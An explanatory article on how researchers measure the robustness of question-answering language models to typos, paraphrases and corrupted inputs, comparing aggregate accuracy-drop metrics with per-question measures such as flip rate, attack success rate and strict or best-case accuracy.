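# Measuring the robustness of question-answering systems: per-question and aggregate methods

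## What does it mean for a question-answering system to be robust?

Question answering is the task of replying correctly to a question in ordinary language. Most current systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Researchers test these systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. An item is a question together with its reference answer and any accompanying passage or image. A system's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly.

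Benchmark questions are mostly clean and well spelled, but the questions people type contain misspellings, odd spacing and irrelevant pasted text, which usually don't change the right answer. A system is robust if it still answers these questions correctly. An aggregate method measures robustness by comparing accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on altered versions, while a per-question method checks which questions the system still answers correctly after they are altered. The two methods can give very different results for the same system.

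### Forms of question answering

In the oldest form of question answering still in wide use, the system reads a passage and finds the answer in it. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer had to be a stretch of text from the paragraph. One paragraph, about precipitation, contains the phrase "falls under gravity". To answer "gravity" when asked what causes precipitation to fall, the system has to work out that "under" here expresses a cause.

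Other benchmarks supply no passage, and the system answers from what it learned in training. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have a single indisputable answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer suite from Google that has 2,104 questions of the same type, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Wikipedia contains all the answers, so a model's training data very probably included them.

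The same suite tests questions about images. One item shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and when it was new. In another part, the system searches the web and answers from what it finds, which helps with questions that take several steps, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Fetching documents and using them to answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, and many commercial assistants work this way.

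Another format is multiple choice, where the system picks one of several options, usually four. Robustness researchers often use two benchmarks of this form. MMLU covers 57 school and university subjects, and ARC-Challenge consists of grade-school science questions.

### How an answer gets its mark

Multiple choice is easy to score, since a program only has to compare the chosen letter with the correct one. Free text is harder. The strictest rule is exact match: the answer counts only if it is identical to a reference answer, apart from punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". A softer rule, F1, gives credit for words in common. It combines precision (the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

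F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Ignoring "the", two of the answer's four words match, so precision is 0.5. Both words of the reference appear in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.67, while exact match is 0. The example comes from Rajpurkar and colleagues, who scored people's answers against one another and got 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most of the mismatches, like this one, came from adding or omitting a few inessential words rather than from real disagreement about the answer.

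Language models make the problem worse because they phrase their answers freely. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models. On average, exact match had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human verdicts, and F1 had a correlation of 0.40. The best alternative, at about 0.85, was to have another language model read the question, the reference and the answer and judge whether the answer was correct. On one dataset, a model scored 13.9% by exact match and 81.2% when graded by a language model.

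Models now usually grade free-text answers, following written instructions with examples. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, graders are told to accept "sasha and malia obama" where the reference gives the full names in the other order. They can also give a third mark, "not attempted", to a reply that never commits to an answer. Model graders make mistakes too. For the image questions, Cheng and colleagues had a grader estimate the share of essential facts each response covered. Its estimates correlated with those of human raters at 0.64, which is decent but leaves room for many wrong marks.

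Scoring rules affect measurements of robustness because they can register changes that no reader would notice. Ho and colleagues found reference answers such as "93.5" where the model had written "93.5%". If a system writes the bare number for a clean question and adds the percent sign when the question contains a typo, exact match counts this as a failure of robustness, even though the system may have understood both versions equally well.

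### Changes that should not matter

Definitions of robustness in the literature are often very broad. The working definition in the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) covers accuracy, safety and fairness under conditions ranging from typos to deliberate manipulation. A narrower definition is enough for question answering. A variant is an altered version of an item, and it is answer-preserving if it has the same correct answer as the original. A system is robust to the extent that it correctly answers both the original items and their answer-preserving variants.

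An altered question tests robustness only if its correct answer stays the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) enforces this condition explicitly, admitting an altered problem to its meaning-preserving tests only if the original numbers and the reference answer are intact. By contrast, *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides a number in a mathematics problem, states the original answer as a known fact, and asks for the hidden number. A model that solves the first problem but fails the second may have memorized the first, but this is not a failure of robustness in the sense used here, because the second problem has a different answer and may be harder.

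Correctness matters as well as consistency. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), a paper on image recognition, defines one measure as the probability that a system's prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. This is useful, but a system that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score.

What researchers can alter depends on the form of the question. If it is multiple choice, they can shuffle the options. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) does this by rotating them through every position. If the question comes with a passage, researchers can damage the passage and leave the question unchanged. For retrieval systems, *RARE* (2025) alters the question, the documents or both, and for one of its scores it keeps the correct document fixed and varies only the question. Researchers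 can also put irrelevant text in front of any question.

### Corruptions and attacks

A question can be altered in two ways. One is corruption, which applies a fixed rule regardless of the system being tested. Tran (2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge in *perturber*, which describes a tool for altering test questions. A model asked "Which is a chemical change?" correctly chose frying an egg. When a rule that imitates typing errors changed the question to "hWahc is a chemical change?", the model chose crushing a piece of bread. Tran picked this example afterwards because the model failed, but the rule did not depend on the model. Across all 1,172 questions in the test, the rule lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

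An attack is an alteration chosen to make the system answer wrongly. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives a well-known example. A system was asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and it correctly answered John Elway. When a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in the fictitious "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the passage, the system answered Jeff Dean.

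Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in mathematical terms. Write f for the system, x for an input and y for its correct label. Corruption robustness is then

average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

which is accuracy averaged over a set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in real life. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

minimum over small changes δ of P( f(x + δ) = y ).

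A corruption test measures a system's average performance on altered questions, while an attack searches for the worst effect a small change can have. Both can use the same edits. For example, a program that misspells each question once, regardless of the system's answer, produces corruptions. If the program instead generates fifty misspellings of each question and keeps any that the system gets wrong, it is an attack.

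Papers do not use the term "adversarial" consistently. Saadat, Asad and Ishmam (2024), in *Contextual Breach*, deleted random characters, swapped words and inserted typing errors in SQuAD passages at five levels of severity, and called all of it "adversarial noise". Their procedure did not use the models' answers, so these are corruptions rather than adversarial changes.

### The four-cell table

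Whichever way the variants arise, the basic record is the same. Each item has one result when clean and one when altered, and each result is right or wrong, which leaves four possibilities. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and then one answer-preserving variant of each:

| | Correct when altered | Wrong when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct when clean** | 730 | 70 (lost) | 800 |
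| **Wrong when clean** | 50 (repaired) | 150 | 200 |
| **Total** | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

A lost answer is one that was right and became wrong, and a repaired answer is the reverse. A typo can repair an answer without giving the system any useful information, because it changes the sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a language model works with). When the model was close to undecided, that change can tip the answer either way.

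In the example, 120 results, 12% of the total, changed between the clean questions and the variants. Accuracy fell only two points, from 80% to 78%, because most of the changes cancelled each other out.

Real tests show the same pattern. One of the rules in Tran's tool swaps easily confused words, so that a question begins "Which off the following". This lowered accuracy by 0.85 points on average, or about ten questions out of 1,172, but changed around fifty of each model's answers. If all fifty changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a typical model lost roughly thirty correct answers and gained twenty.

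An aggregate method uses only the totals in the margins of the table, 800 and 780. These show that the system lost 20 more answers than it repaired, but not how many there were of each. The system could have lost 20 correct answers and repaired none, or lost 220 and repaired all 200 of its original errors, so the number of changed results could be anything from 20 to 420. A per-item method can tell these cases apart because it keeps the pairing between each item and its variant. However, it needs the individual results, which many published benchmark scores don't include.

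Different per-item measures draw on different cells, and papers define "flip" differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only lost answers as flips, which would give 70 in the example. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compares language models with compressed versions of themselves, counts both losses and repairs, which would give 120. Hanna and Feng count any change in the chosen option, including a move from one wrong option to another. The example would then yield 120 plus some unknown part of the 150 items that were wrong both times. For the compressed models, including moves between wrong options would have raised the count by 19% on one benchmark and by 43% on MMLU.

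Most per-item measures, like aggregate ones, end in a single average over the whole test, but they differ in what they average. In the example, each item can be scored −1 if its answer was lost, +1 if it was repaired and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is (50 − 70)/1,000 = −0.02, the two-point fall in accuracy. The mean of their absolute values is 120/1,000 = 0.12, the share of items whose answers were either lost or repaired.

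*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports both averages for eight models that read thousands of meaningless made-up words before each question. With reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 gained 0.1 points in accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, but the average size of the change per question was 5.4 points after correcting for chance variation.

Zhang and colleagues' figures come from a finer version of the four-cell table. A language model that picks its words partly at random can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so a single run is a crude measure of how it does on that question. The researchers therefore asked each question twenty times without the extra words and twenty times with them, using ten different pieces of nonsense text. A question that goes from eighteen correct answers to twelve has a change of −0.3, but in the four-cell table it would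 count as either lost or unchanged.

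## How is accuracy under corruption measured, and what does it estimate?

To measure accuracy under corruption, researchers choose corruptions and a severity for each, apply them to the whole test set, and score the answers as usual. They then average the scores and compare the result with clean accuracy.

The best-known version of this procedure comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich started with ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and made the ImageNet-C benchmark by damaging the test images in 15 ways, such as electronic noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. Each type of damage has five severities, so a system labels 75 damaged copies of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged developers from training on these corruptions, since a system trained on a particular blur will look more robust than it is. They supplied four other corruptions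 for development.

### Four ways to compare clean and corrupted accuracy

Write A_clean for clean accuracy and A_corr for accuracy under corruption. The simplest comparison is the absolute drop:

absolute drop = A_clean − A_corr

For the system in the four-cell table, which went from 80% to 78%, this is two points. The performance drop rate (PDR) divides the drop by clean accuracy:

PDR = (A_clean − A_corr) / A_clean = 1 − A_corr / A_clean

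Here the performance drop rate (PDR), which is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, is 2.5%. *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of attacks on the instructions given to language models, introduced this rate because absolute drops are hard to compare across tasks with different scoring rules and starting levels. A negative PDR means that accuracy rose. PDR and the absolute drop can rank systems in opposite orders. A system that falls from 90% to 81% loses nine points and has a PDR of 10%, while one that falls from 40% to 34% loses six points but has a PDR of 15%.

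*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) computes the PDR from the number of correct answers with the altered instruction and the number with the original one. Answers that become correct therefore offset answers that become wrong, which doesn't happen in an attack success rate. Using counts for the whole test also prevents a few improved questions from dominating the result, as they can when researchers compute a PDR for each question and average the results. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a question whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a PDR of −700%, while one that falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a PDR of only 87.5%. A question's PDR is undefined if its clean score is zero and its altered score is not.

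Hendrycks and Dietterich used error rates (one minus accuracy) and compared each system with a baseline, the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. They did this because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. If E(s) is a system's error rate at severity s of some corruption, then

corruption error = Σ E_system(s) / Σ E_baseline(s),

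where both sums run over the five severities. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. The relative corruption error subtracts each system's clean error first, so that only the added errors count:

relative corruption error = Σ (E_system(s) − E_system,clean) / Σ (E_baseline(s) − E_baseline,clean)

Suppose there is one corruption at one severity, with these results:

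| | Clean error | Error under corruption | Absolute drop in accuracy | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 18.8% |
| **Baseline** | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 16.7% |

The system's corruption error is 35/50 = 0.70, so it makes 30% fewer errors than the baseline on corrupted inputs. But its relative corruption error is 15/10 = 1.5, because corruption lowers its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 10 for the baseline.

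This happened with ResNet-50, a later image classifier, which had a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE was 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had come mostly from higher accuracy in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed. Both measures can improve together, though, as they did in a larger network, ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

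Of the two systems in the table, the one with 20% clean error is the better choice because it is more accurate on both clean and corrupted inputs, and therefore on any mixture of them. Degradation is instead useful for judging how far a published clean score overstates accuracy on corrupted inputs. The overstatement is 15 points for the system and 10 for the baseline.

Both corruption errors also depend on which baseline is used. If the baseline's error had risen from 40% to only 41%, the system's relative corruption error would have been 15 instead of 1.5, with no change in the system's own answers.

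The same paper includes a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which measures the stability of a system's labels rather than their accuracy. In each sequence of more than 30 frames, an image slowly tilts, slides or brightens, and the score is how often the label changes from one frame to the next. For random noise, each frame is compared with the clean image instead. When images gradually changed in scale, the classifier ResNet-18 switched labels between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time. VGG, an older family of networks, was less accurate than the ResNets on corrupted images, but its labels were sometimes at least as stable.

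### Corrupted passages

Saadat and colleagues tested five models from the BERT family, which are small language models that find the answer in a passage. They used 30,000 questions about SQuAD passages damaged by seven types of corruption. The severity level sets the number of edits per sentence, from one for every five words at level 1 to as many edits as words at level 5.

The reported accuracy is the average similarity between the model's answer and the reference answer, not the share of correct answers. A program computes this similarity by turning both answers into lists of numbers. Deleting characters lowered the score of DeBERTa, one of the stronger models, from 0.993 to 0.933 at level 1 and 0.785 at level 5. Grammatical mistakes lowered it only to 0.922 at level 5.

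Their "Robustness Index" is essentially the PDR averaged over the five levels, so it depends on the clean score as well as the size of the drop. Under character deletion, BERT lost an average of 0.17, less than ELECTRA (0.19) or RoBERTa (0.20). But BERT's clean score was only 0.765, while the other two started above 0.95, so BERT's index was the worst of the three, at 0.221, against 0.195 for ELECTRA and 0.206 for RoBERTa.

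Some of the measured drop in score also comes from misspelled answers. These models copy their answers from the passage, so when the passage had lost some of its letters, DeBERTa answered "hg voltag" instead of "high voltage". It had found the right place in the text, but its score fell because the answer was less similar to the reference.

### Corrupted images

*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) followed the ImageNet-C design more closely. The dataset had 3,000 images and about 16,000 questions. Applying 14 corruptions to each image at five severities produced 210,000 damaged images. An answer got full marks if it matched the answers of at least three human annotators, and partial marks if it matched one or two.

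The most accurate of the six models was LLaVA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model that accepts images. It scored 0.798 on clean images and 0.725 on average under corruption, a relative drop of 9.2%. ViLT, which has fewer than 90 million parameters, scored 0.713 and 0.657, a drop of 7.8%. The larger model was more accurate on corrupted images even though its accuracy fell more. The type of corruption mattered more than the choice between these two models. Shot noise, a kind of graininess, reduced the six models' accuracy by 23.6% on average, while brightness changes reduced it by 6.6%.

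Ishmam and colleagues also combined five measures into one robustness score. These include the average error, the rise in error at the mildest severity, and the slope of the error as severity increases. ViLT ranked as the most robust model when the measures had equal weights, but LLaVA-13B ranked first when average error got 60% of the weight. The researchers present the adjustable weights as an advantage because users can fit them to their own circumstances. That is reasonable, but it also means that users must decide how much each measure matters before they can use the score to determine which model is more robust.

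Averaging over severities can hide odd results. A third model, PNP, captions an image and answers from the captions. Its average relative drop was 31%, by far the worst. The supplement to *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* lists the error at each severity. PNP's error jumps from 35% on clean images to between 57% and 60% at the mildest level of all 14 corruptions, including slight brightening, then rises slowly as severity increases. Such a uniform jump may come from a difference in how the researchers ran the clean and damaged images rather than from the damage itself.

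### Altered questions and documents

*RARE* tests retrieval systems with 6,000 questions about company filings, economic surveys and housing policy reports. It alters the questions with typos, synonyms, grammatical changes and irrelevant additions. It alters the documents by translating them into another language and back, deleting the answer, or replacing them with the results of a real search.

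Its scores are the shares of responses that count as robust. The nine models scored between 0.549 and 0.645 when only the question varied, and between 0.363 and 0.506 when the document varied. Because clean accuracy isn't subtracted, these scores don't show how much the alterations reduced accuracy. A model with a low score may have done badly on the unaltered questions too. The document score also mixes two abilities, answering correctly despite a corruption and recognizing when the answer is unavailable. A model gets credit for replying that the information is not available if the document lacks the answer and the model doesn't know it.

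Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler experiment in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, adding a single word to each question. They took 300 questions each from ARC-Easy (grade-school science), MMLU and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), appended a polite word, a random word such as "banana", or an insult of varying strength, and compared the accuracy of seven models with and without the added word. Random words lowered the accuracy of all seven, though the weakest model's drop could have been due to chance. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 59.1% to 45.9%. Polite words generally did less harm. In six of the seven models, random words lowered accuracy more than strong profanity did, so tone can't fully explain the drops.

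These drops depend heavily on the setup, in which the models had to answer in a single token and the added word came at the end of the question. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, most of the effects disappeared. A random word then lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 79.4% to 77.7%. The word's position also mattered: strong profanity lowered Gemini's accuracy by 20.5% relative to the clean score when it came at the end of the question, but by only 1.8% when it came in the middle.

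The study also shows that a few extra correct answers can produce a large relative gain when clean accuracy is close to zero. The smallest Llama model solved 2.7% of the arithmetic problems without an added word and 4.8% with a polite one. That is a relative gain of 81%, but only about six or seven more correct answers out of 300.

### What the average stands for

Because it is an average over corruptions, accuracy under corruption is the accuracy to expect if users' inputs were damaged in the chosen ways and in the chosen proportions. Most real inputs are not damaged at all, so a forecast for actual use also needs the share q of inputs that are:

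expected accuracy = (1 − q) × A_clean + q × A_corr

The system in the worked example is 80% accurate on clean inputs and 65% accurate on corrupted ones. If one input in ten is corrupted, its expected accuracy is 78.5%.

The aggregate method's main attraction is that it forecasts accuracy for a whole population of inputs, and it takes fairly little work. The alterations don't depend on the system, so researchers can make them once and reuse them for every model. Since only the totals matter, the clean and corrupted questions can differ, as long as both are random samples from the same source. Testing every corruption at every severity is still a lot of work, and the image benchmark above requires over a million answers from each model. But someone who only wants the average can give each question one randomly chosen corruption, which takes no more work than running the test twice.

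The forecast depends on the proportions assumed for each corruption and severity, which researchers rarely measure. They usually weight them all equally, which is convenient but not necessarily realistic. The choice of weights can change which system scores higher. In the results of Ishmam and colleagues, the model BLIP was more accurate under corruption than VLE, by 0.710 to 0.693. Most of that lead came from the four types of image noise, on which BLIP averaged 0.696 and VLE 0.653. On snow, brightness, contrast and saturation, VLE was slightly ahead, by 0.729 to 0.723. A buyer who expects photographs taken outdoors in changing light might reasonably prefer VLE despite its lower overall score.

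*RARE* reports a similar case. GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than Qwen3-14B when only the question varied (0.612 versus 0.586), but much lower on the overall score, which averages over every combination of questions and documents (0.422 versus 0.566).

The severity of artificial corruptions is just as hard to get right. *NoiseQA* (2021) compared simulated errors with real ones made by people and machines. To simulate errors in spoken questions, it had a computer voice read the questions to a speech recognizer, which got 17% of the words wrong. The recognizer got 31% wrong when people read them aloud. For typed questions, however, real typing was cleaner than the simulation. A test that gave both simulations equal weight would have been too easy for spoken questions and too hard for typed ones, and the average score would not have shown either problem.

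Repeating the test on more benchmarks helps with uncertainty about the choice of benchmark. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures changes in accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks and computes its confidence intervals by resampling the benchmarks. These intervals indicate how much the average drop might vary with the choice of benchmark, but not with the choice of corruptions, which stays the same throughout.

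Clean accuracy limits what any of the drop measures can show. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a system that starts at 40% can lose 15 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 90% can lose 65. A small drop can therefore mean that a system is robust or that it started close to chance. It's best to report clean accuracy and accuracy under corruption together, so that readers can calculate both the absolute drop and the PDR.

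### Changing the dataset instead

Another aggregate test replaces the questions with ones from other datasets, a change called dataset shift. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other reading comprehension datasets, with sources such as Amazon reviews, news articles, movie plots and medical papers. Dataset shift involves no artificial corruption, and Awadalla and colleagues argue that it is closer to the difficulties systems meet in practice.

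Almost all the models did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. But models with a higher score on SQuAD also tended to have a higher score elsewhere, in a fairly predictable way, so the raw drop says little about whether a particular model is unusual. The researchers therefore fitted a trend to the models that had been fully trained on SQuAD, and measured how far each model lay above or below it:

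effective robustness = score on the other datasets − score the trend predicts from SQuAD

Suppose that fully trained models with an F1 of 80 on SQuAD typically score 55 on another test set. A model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 62 on the other set has an effective robustness of 7. Effective robustness handles the dependence on clean accuracy better than a PDR does, because it compares a model with others with the same clean accuracy. However, fitting the trend requires a large collection of models, and the result depends on which models are included.

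Models given only instructions, or a few worked examples in the prompt, lay well above the trend. The best fully trained model beat the best model given worked examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Two training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference. The models in this study are old, but people now mostly use language models through prompts, the more robust approach here.

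A drop under dataset shift is harder to interpret than a drop under corruption. A question about a medical paper is not a variant of one about a Wikipedia article, so it may be harder, and a system that gets it wrong has not lost an answer it previously had. Corruption keeps the questions the same, so if the alterations are answer-preserving and the drop is larger than chance would produce, the alterations caused it. One of the 15 datasets consists of new questions about Wikipedia articles, collected in much the same way as SQuAD, and the models scored nearly as well on it as on SQuAD itself. Most of the drop on the other datasets must therefore come from their different texts and types of question, rather than from the questions being new.

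## How is robustness measured one question at a time?

When each question has one variant, any per-question measure can be calculated from the four-cell table. In the example of 1,000 questions, the system answered 730 correctly both times, 70 correctly only in the original version, 50 correctly only in the variant, and 150 incorrectly both times.

### Measures from the four-cell table

Write K for the number of correct answers the system kept, L for the number it lost, R for the number it repaired, and N for the total number of questions. The common per-question measures are then:

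| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate (ASR)** | L / (K + L) | 70/800 = 8.75% |
| **Retention** | K / (K + L) | 730/800 = 91.25% |
| **Flip rate** | (L + R) / N | 120/1,000 = 12% |
| **Strict accuracy** | K / N | 730/1,000 = 73% |
| **Best-case accuracy** | (K + L + R) / N | 850/1,000 = 85% |

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, and retention is the share that stay correct, so the two add up to 100%. The flip rate counts changes both from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly in every version, while best-case accuracy is the share it answers correctly in at least one.

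ASR can also describe a corruption, because the calculation is the same whether or not anyone chose the alteration to cause errors. An attack that tries many variants of each question will usually have a higher ASR because it has more chances to succeed.

*Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a successful attack. The model's answer to the original text must match the reference, its answer to the altered text must differ from the reference by more than a threshold, and the two texts must have nearly the same meaning. Requiring a correct original answer keeps existing mistakes out of the count. Without this requirement, all 220 wrong answers to the altered questions in the example would count as successes, a rate of 22%, although the system had already got 150 of those questions wrong before they were altered. Dividing the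 70 newly wrong answers by all 1,000 questions, instead of the 800 originally answered correctly, would give 7% rather than 8.75%.

ASR is hard to compare between systems because the eligible questions depend on the system. If a weaker system answers only 400 of the clean questions correctly, its ASR covers those 400, which are probably the easier ones. A fairer comparison uses only the questions whose clean versions both systems answered correctly.

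### How the attack success rate relates to the drop in accuracy

The system has K + L correct answers on the clean questions and K + R on the altered ones. The kept answers cancel when one total is subtracted from the other:

absolute drop = (L − R) / N

PDR = (L − R) / (K + L)

ASR = L / (K + L)

In the example, the drop is 2 points, the PDR is 2.5% and the ASR is 8.75%. ASR exceeds PDR by R / (K + L), which is 50/800, or 6.25 points. The two are equal only if there are no repaired answers or if the calculation leaves them out.

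Attacks often leave repaired answers uncounted. A program that searches for harmful changes can skip the 200 questions the system already gets wrong and score them as wrong, since changing them can't lower accuracy. Accuracy after the attack is then 730/1,000, or 73%, instead of 78%. The drop becomes 7 points and the PDR 7/80 = 8.75%, the same as the ASR. Comparing an accuracy "under attack" with an accuracy under corruption therefore requires knowing how the questions that were wrong from the start were handled.

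Strict and best-case accuracy fit into the same algebra:

strict accuracy = clean accuracy × retention

best-case accuracy − strict accuracy = flip rate

strict accuracy + best-case accuracy = clean accuracy + altered accuracy

In the example, 0.80 × 0.9125 = 0.73, 85 − 73 = 12, and 73 + 85 = 80 + 78. The last equation holds because each side counts every kept answer twice and every lost or repaired answer once.

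A reader can use these relations to calculate figures that a paper leaves out. The share of questions lost is half the sum of the flip rate and the drop, (12 + 2)/2 = 7%, and the share repaired is half their difference, (12 − 2)/2 = 5%. Clean and altered accuracy alone don't determine these shares. In the example, they are consistent with anything from 20 to 220 lost answers, so the ASR could be anywhere from 2.5% to 27.5%. When accuracy falls, the PDR is the lowest ASR consistent with the totals.

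### Several variants of each question

When each question has more than one version, researchers have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a system answers four questions in five versions each, and gets 5, 4, 2 and 0 of the versions right. Its average accuracy is 11/20, or 55%. Its strict accuracy is 25%, because it gets every version right for only one question. Its best-case accuracy is 75%, because it gets at least one version right for three questions.

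Another option is to take a vote among the five answers to each question. If the correct answer needs a majority, the system scores 50%. If it only needs to be the most common answer, the system may score 75%, because the question with two correct answers also passes if its three wrong answers are all different.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Stanford's HELM benchmark, defines robustness by the worst version of each question:

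robustness = average over questions of (lowest mark among the question's versions)

If each mark is 0 or 1, this is strict accuracy. If the marks are F1 scores, each question gets its lowest F1. The alterations are mild, such as lowercase text, common misspellings and changing "she is" to "she's". The original question is always one of the versions, so robustness can't exceed accuracy, and a system gets no credit when an alteration turns a wrong answer into a right one.

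For a test scored this way, readers can calculate the ASR from the two published scores. In the example, it is 1 − 73/80 = 8.75%. With several variants, the same calculation gives the share of originally correct answers that at least one variant made wrong, which is the success rate of an attack that tries every variant on a fixed list. The HELM researchers did not search for more harmful changes because that would have required many queries adapted to each model, which was not feasible for a benchmark of that size.

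Cho and Watson (2025), in *MultiQ&A*, applied worst-case and best-case scoring to 376,201 questions from a dozen or so datasets. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each question in five ways, then had separate copies of the same model answer the original and the five rewrites. The results, weighted by the size of each dataset, were:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 68.6% |
| Average over all six versions | 63.9% |
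| Most common answer | 67.4% |
| Strict accuracy | 44.3% |
| Best-case accuracy | 79.4% |

Average accuracy was less than five points below clean accuracy, but strict accuracy was 24 points below. By the formula above, 35% of the originally correct answers became wrong under at least one rewrite. This share was about 25% when the model had a passage to read and about 41% when it had neither a passage nor a list of options.

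Some of these losses have causes other than the wording. Cho and Watson used a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even if the question had stayed the same. Some rewrites also changed the meaning of the question. For example, a question about what organisms break down decaying plants in moist forests became one about what type of forest they live in. A single faulty rewrite can make a question fail under strict scoring, though it has little effect on an average over six versions.

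### Why the number of variants matters

Adding a variant can only lower strict accuracy or leave it unchanged, because a question that has passed so far may fail in the new version, but one that has already failed can't pass again. Best-case accuracy can only rise or stay the same. The average and the vote can move either way.

Strict accuracy falls as more versions of each question are added, and how fast it falls depends on how the errors are spread. If a system has a 90% chance of answering any version correctly, independently of the others, its strict accuracy is 0.9 raised to the number of versions. That is 81% with two versions, 53% with six and 12% with twenty. If the system instead fails every version of the same 10% of questions and answers the rest correctly, its strict accuracy stays at 90%. Real systems fall somewhere in between, so a strict score is hard to interpret without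 knowing how many versions were used.

Best-case accuracy has a similar problem, because guessing can raise it. Cho and Watson give the formulas for a system that guesses among k options in each of v + 1 versions:

strict accuracy = (1/k)^(v+1)

best-case accuracy = 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^(v+1)

With six versions of each question, guessing among four options gives a strict accuracy of 0.02% and a best-case accuracy of 82%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives a best-case accuracy of 98.4%, which is higher than the 93.2% GPT-3.5 Turbo scored on the validation questions of BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark. The model did far better than guessing on clean accuracy (71.5%) and on strict accuracy (33.5%, against 1.6% for guessing). Its best-case accuracy was lower because its answers varied less across versions than random guesses do.

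This matters because best-case accuracy is sometimes treated as a measure of what a model knows. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, argue for treating it this way when answers are free text. A model asked for the capital of France has thousands of cities to choose from, so answering even one of several paraphrases correctly is good evidence that it knows the fact. This argument is persuasive when many answers are plausible, but much less so for multiple-choice questions or free-text questions with only two or three likely answers.

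### A check on real answers

A majority vote combines the answers to several altered versions of a question into one result, so the four-cell table can be used again. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's answer to the original question with its majority result across the paraphrases. They turned off random word choice and marked each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They took the vote over these marks, so different wrong answers counted together as incorrect.

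GPT-4.1 answered 405 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Correct by vote | Not correct by vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct on original wording** | 291 | 18 (lost) | 309 |
| **Not correct on original wording** | 13 (repaired) | 83 | 96 |
| **Total** | 304 | 101 | 405 |

The model lost 18 of its correct answers (5.8%) and corrected 13 of its wrong ones (13.5%). Wrong answers were more than twice as likely to flip, but losses outnumbered corrections because the model had started with over three times as many right answers as wrong ones. Accuracy therefore fell by (18 − 13)/405, or 1.2 points, while the flip rate was (18 + 13)/405, or 7.7%.

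The published "mismatch rate" is higher, at 9.1%, because it counts any change of mark. The difference is six questions that moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

The vote also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary across paraphrases of a question. GPT-4.1 was correct by vote on 75.1% of the questions, but it answered every paraphrase correctly for only 58.5% and at least one correctly for 85.7%.

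### Consistency without reference answers

Unlike the measures described so far, self-consistency doesn't require a reference answer, because it measures only whether the system gives the same answer to both versions of a question. It can therefore be used to test a system on questions whose correct answers nobody has recorded, including real questions from users.

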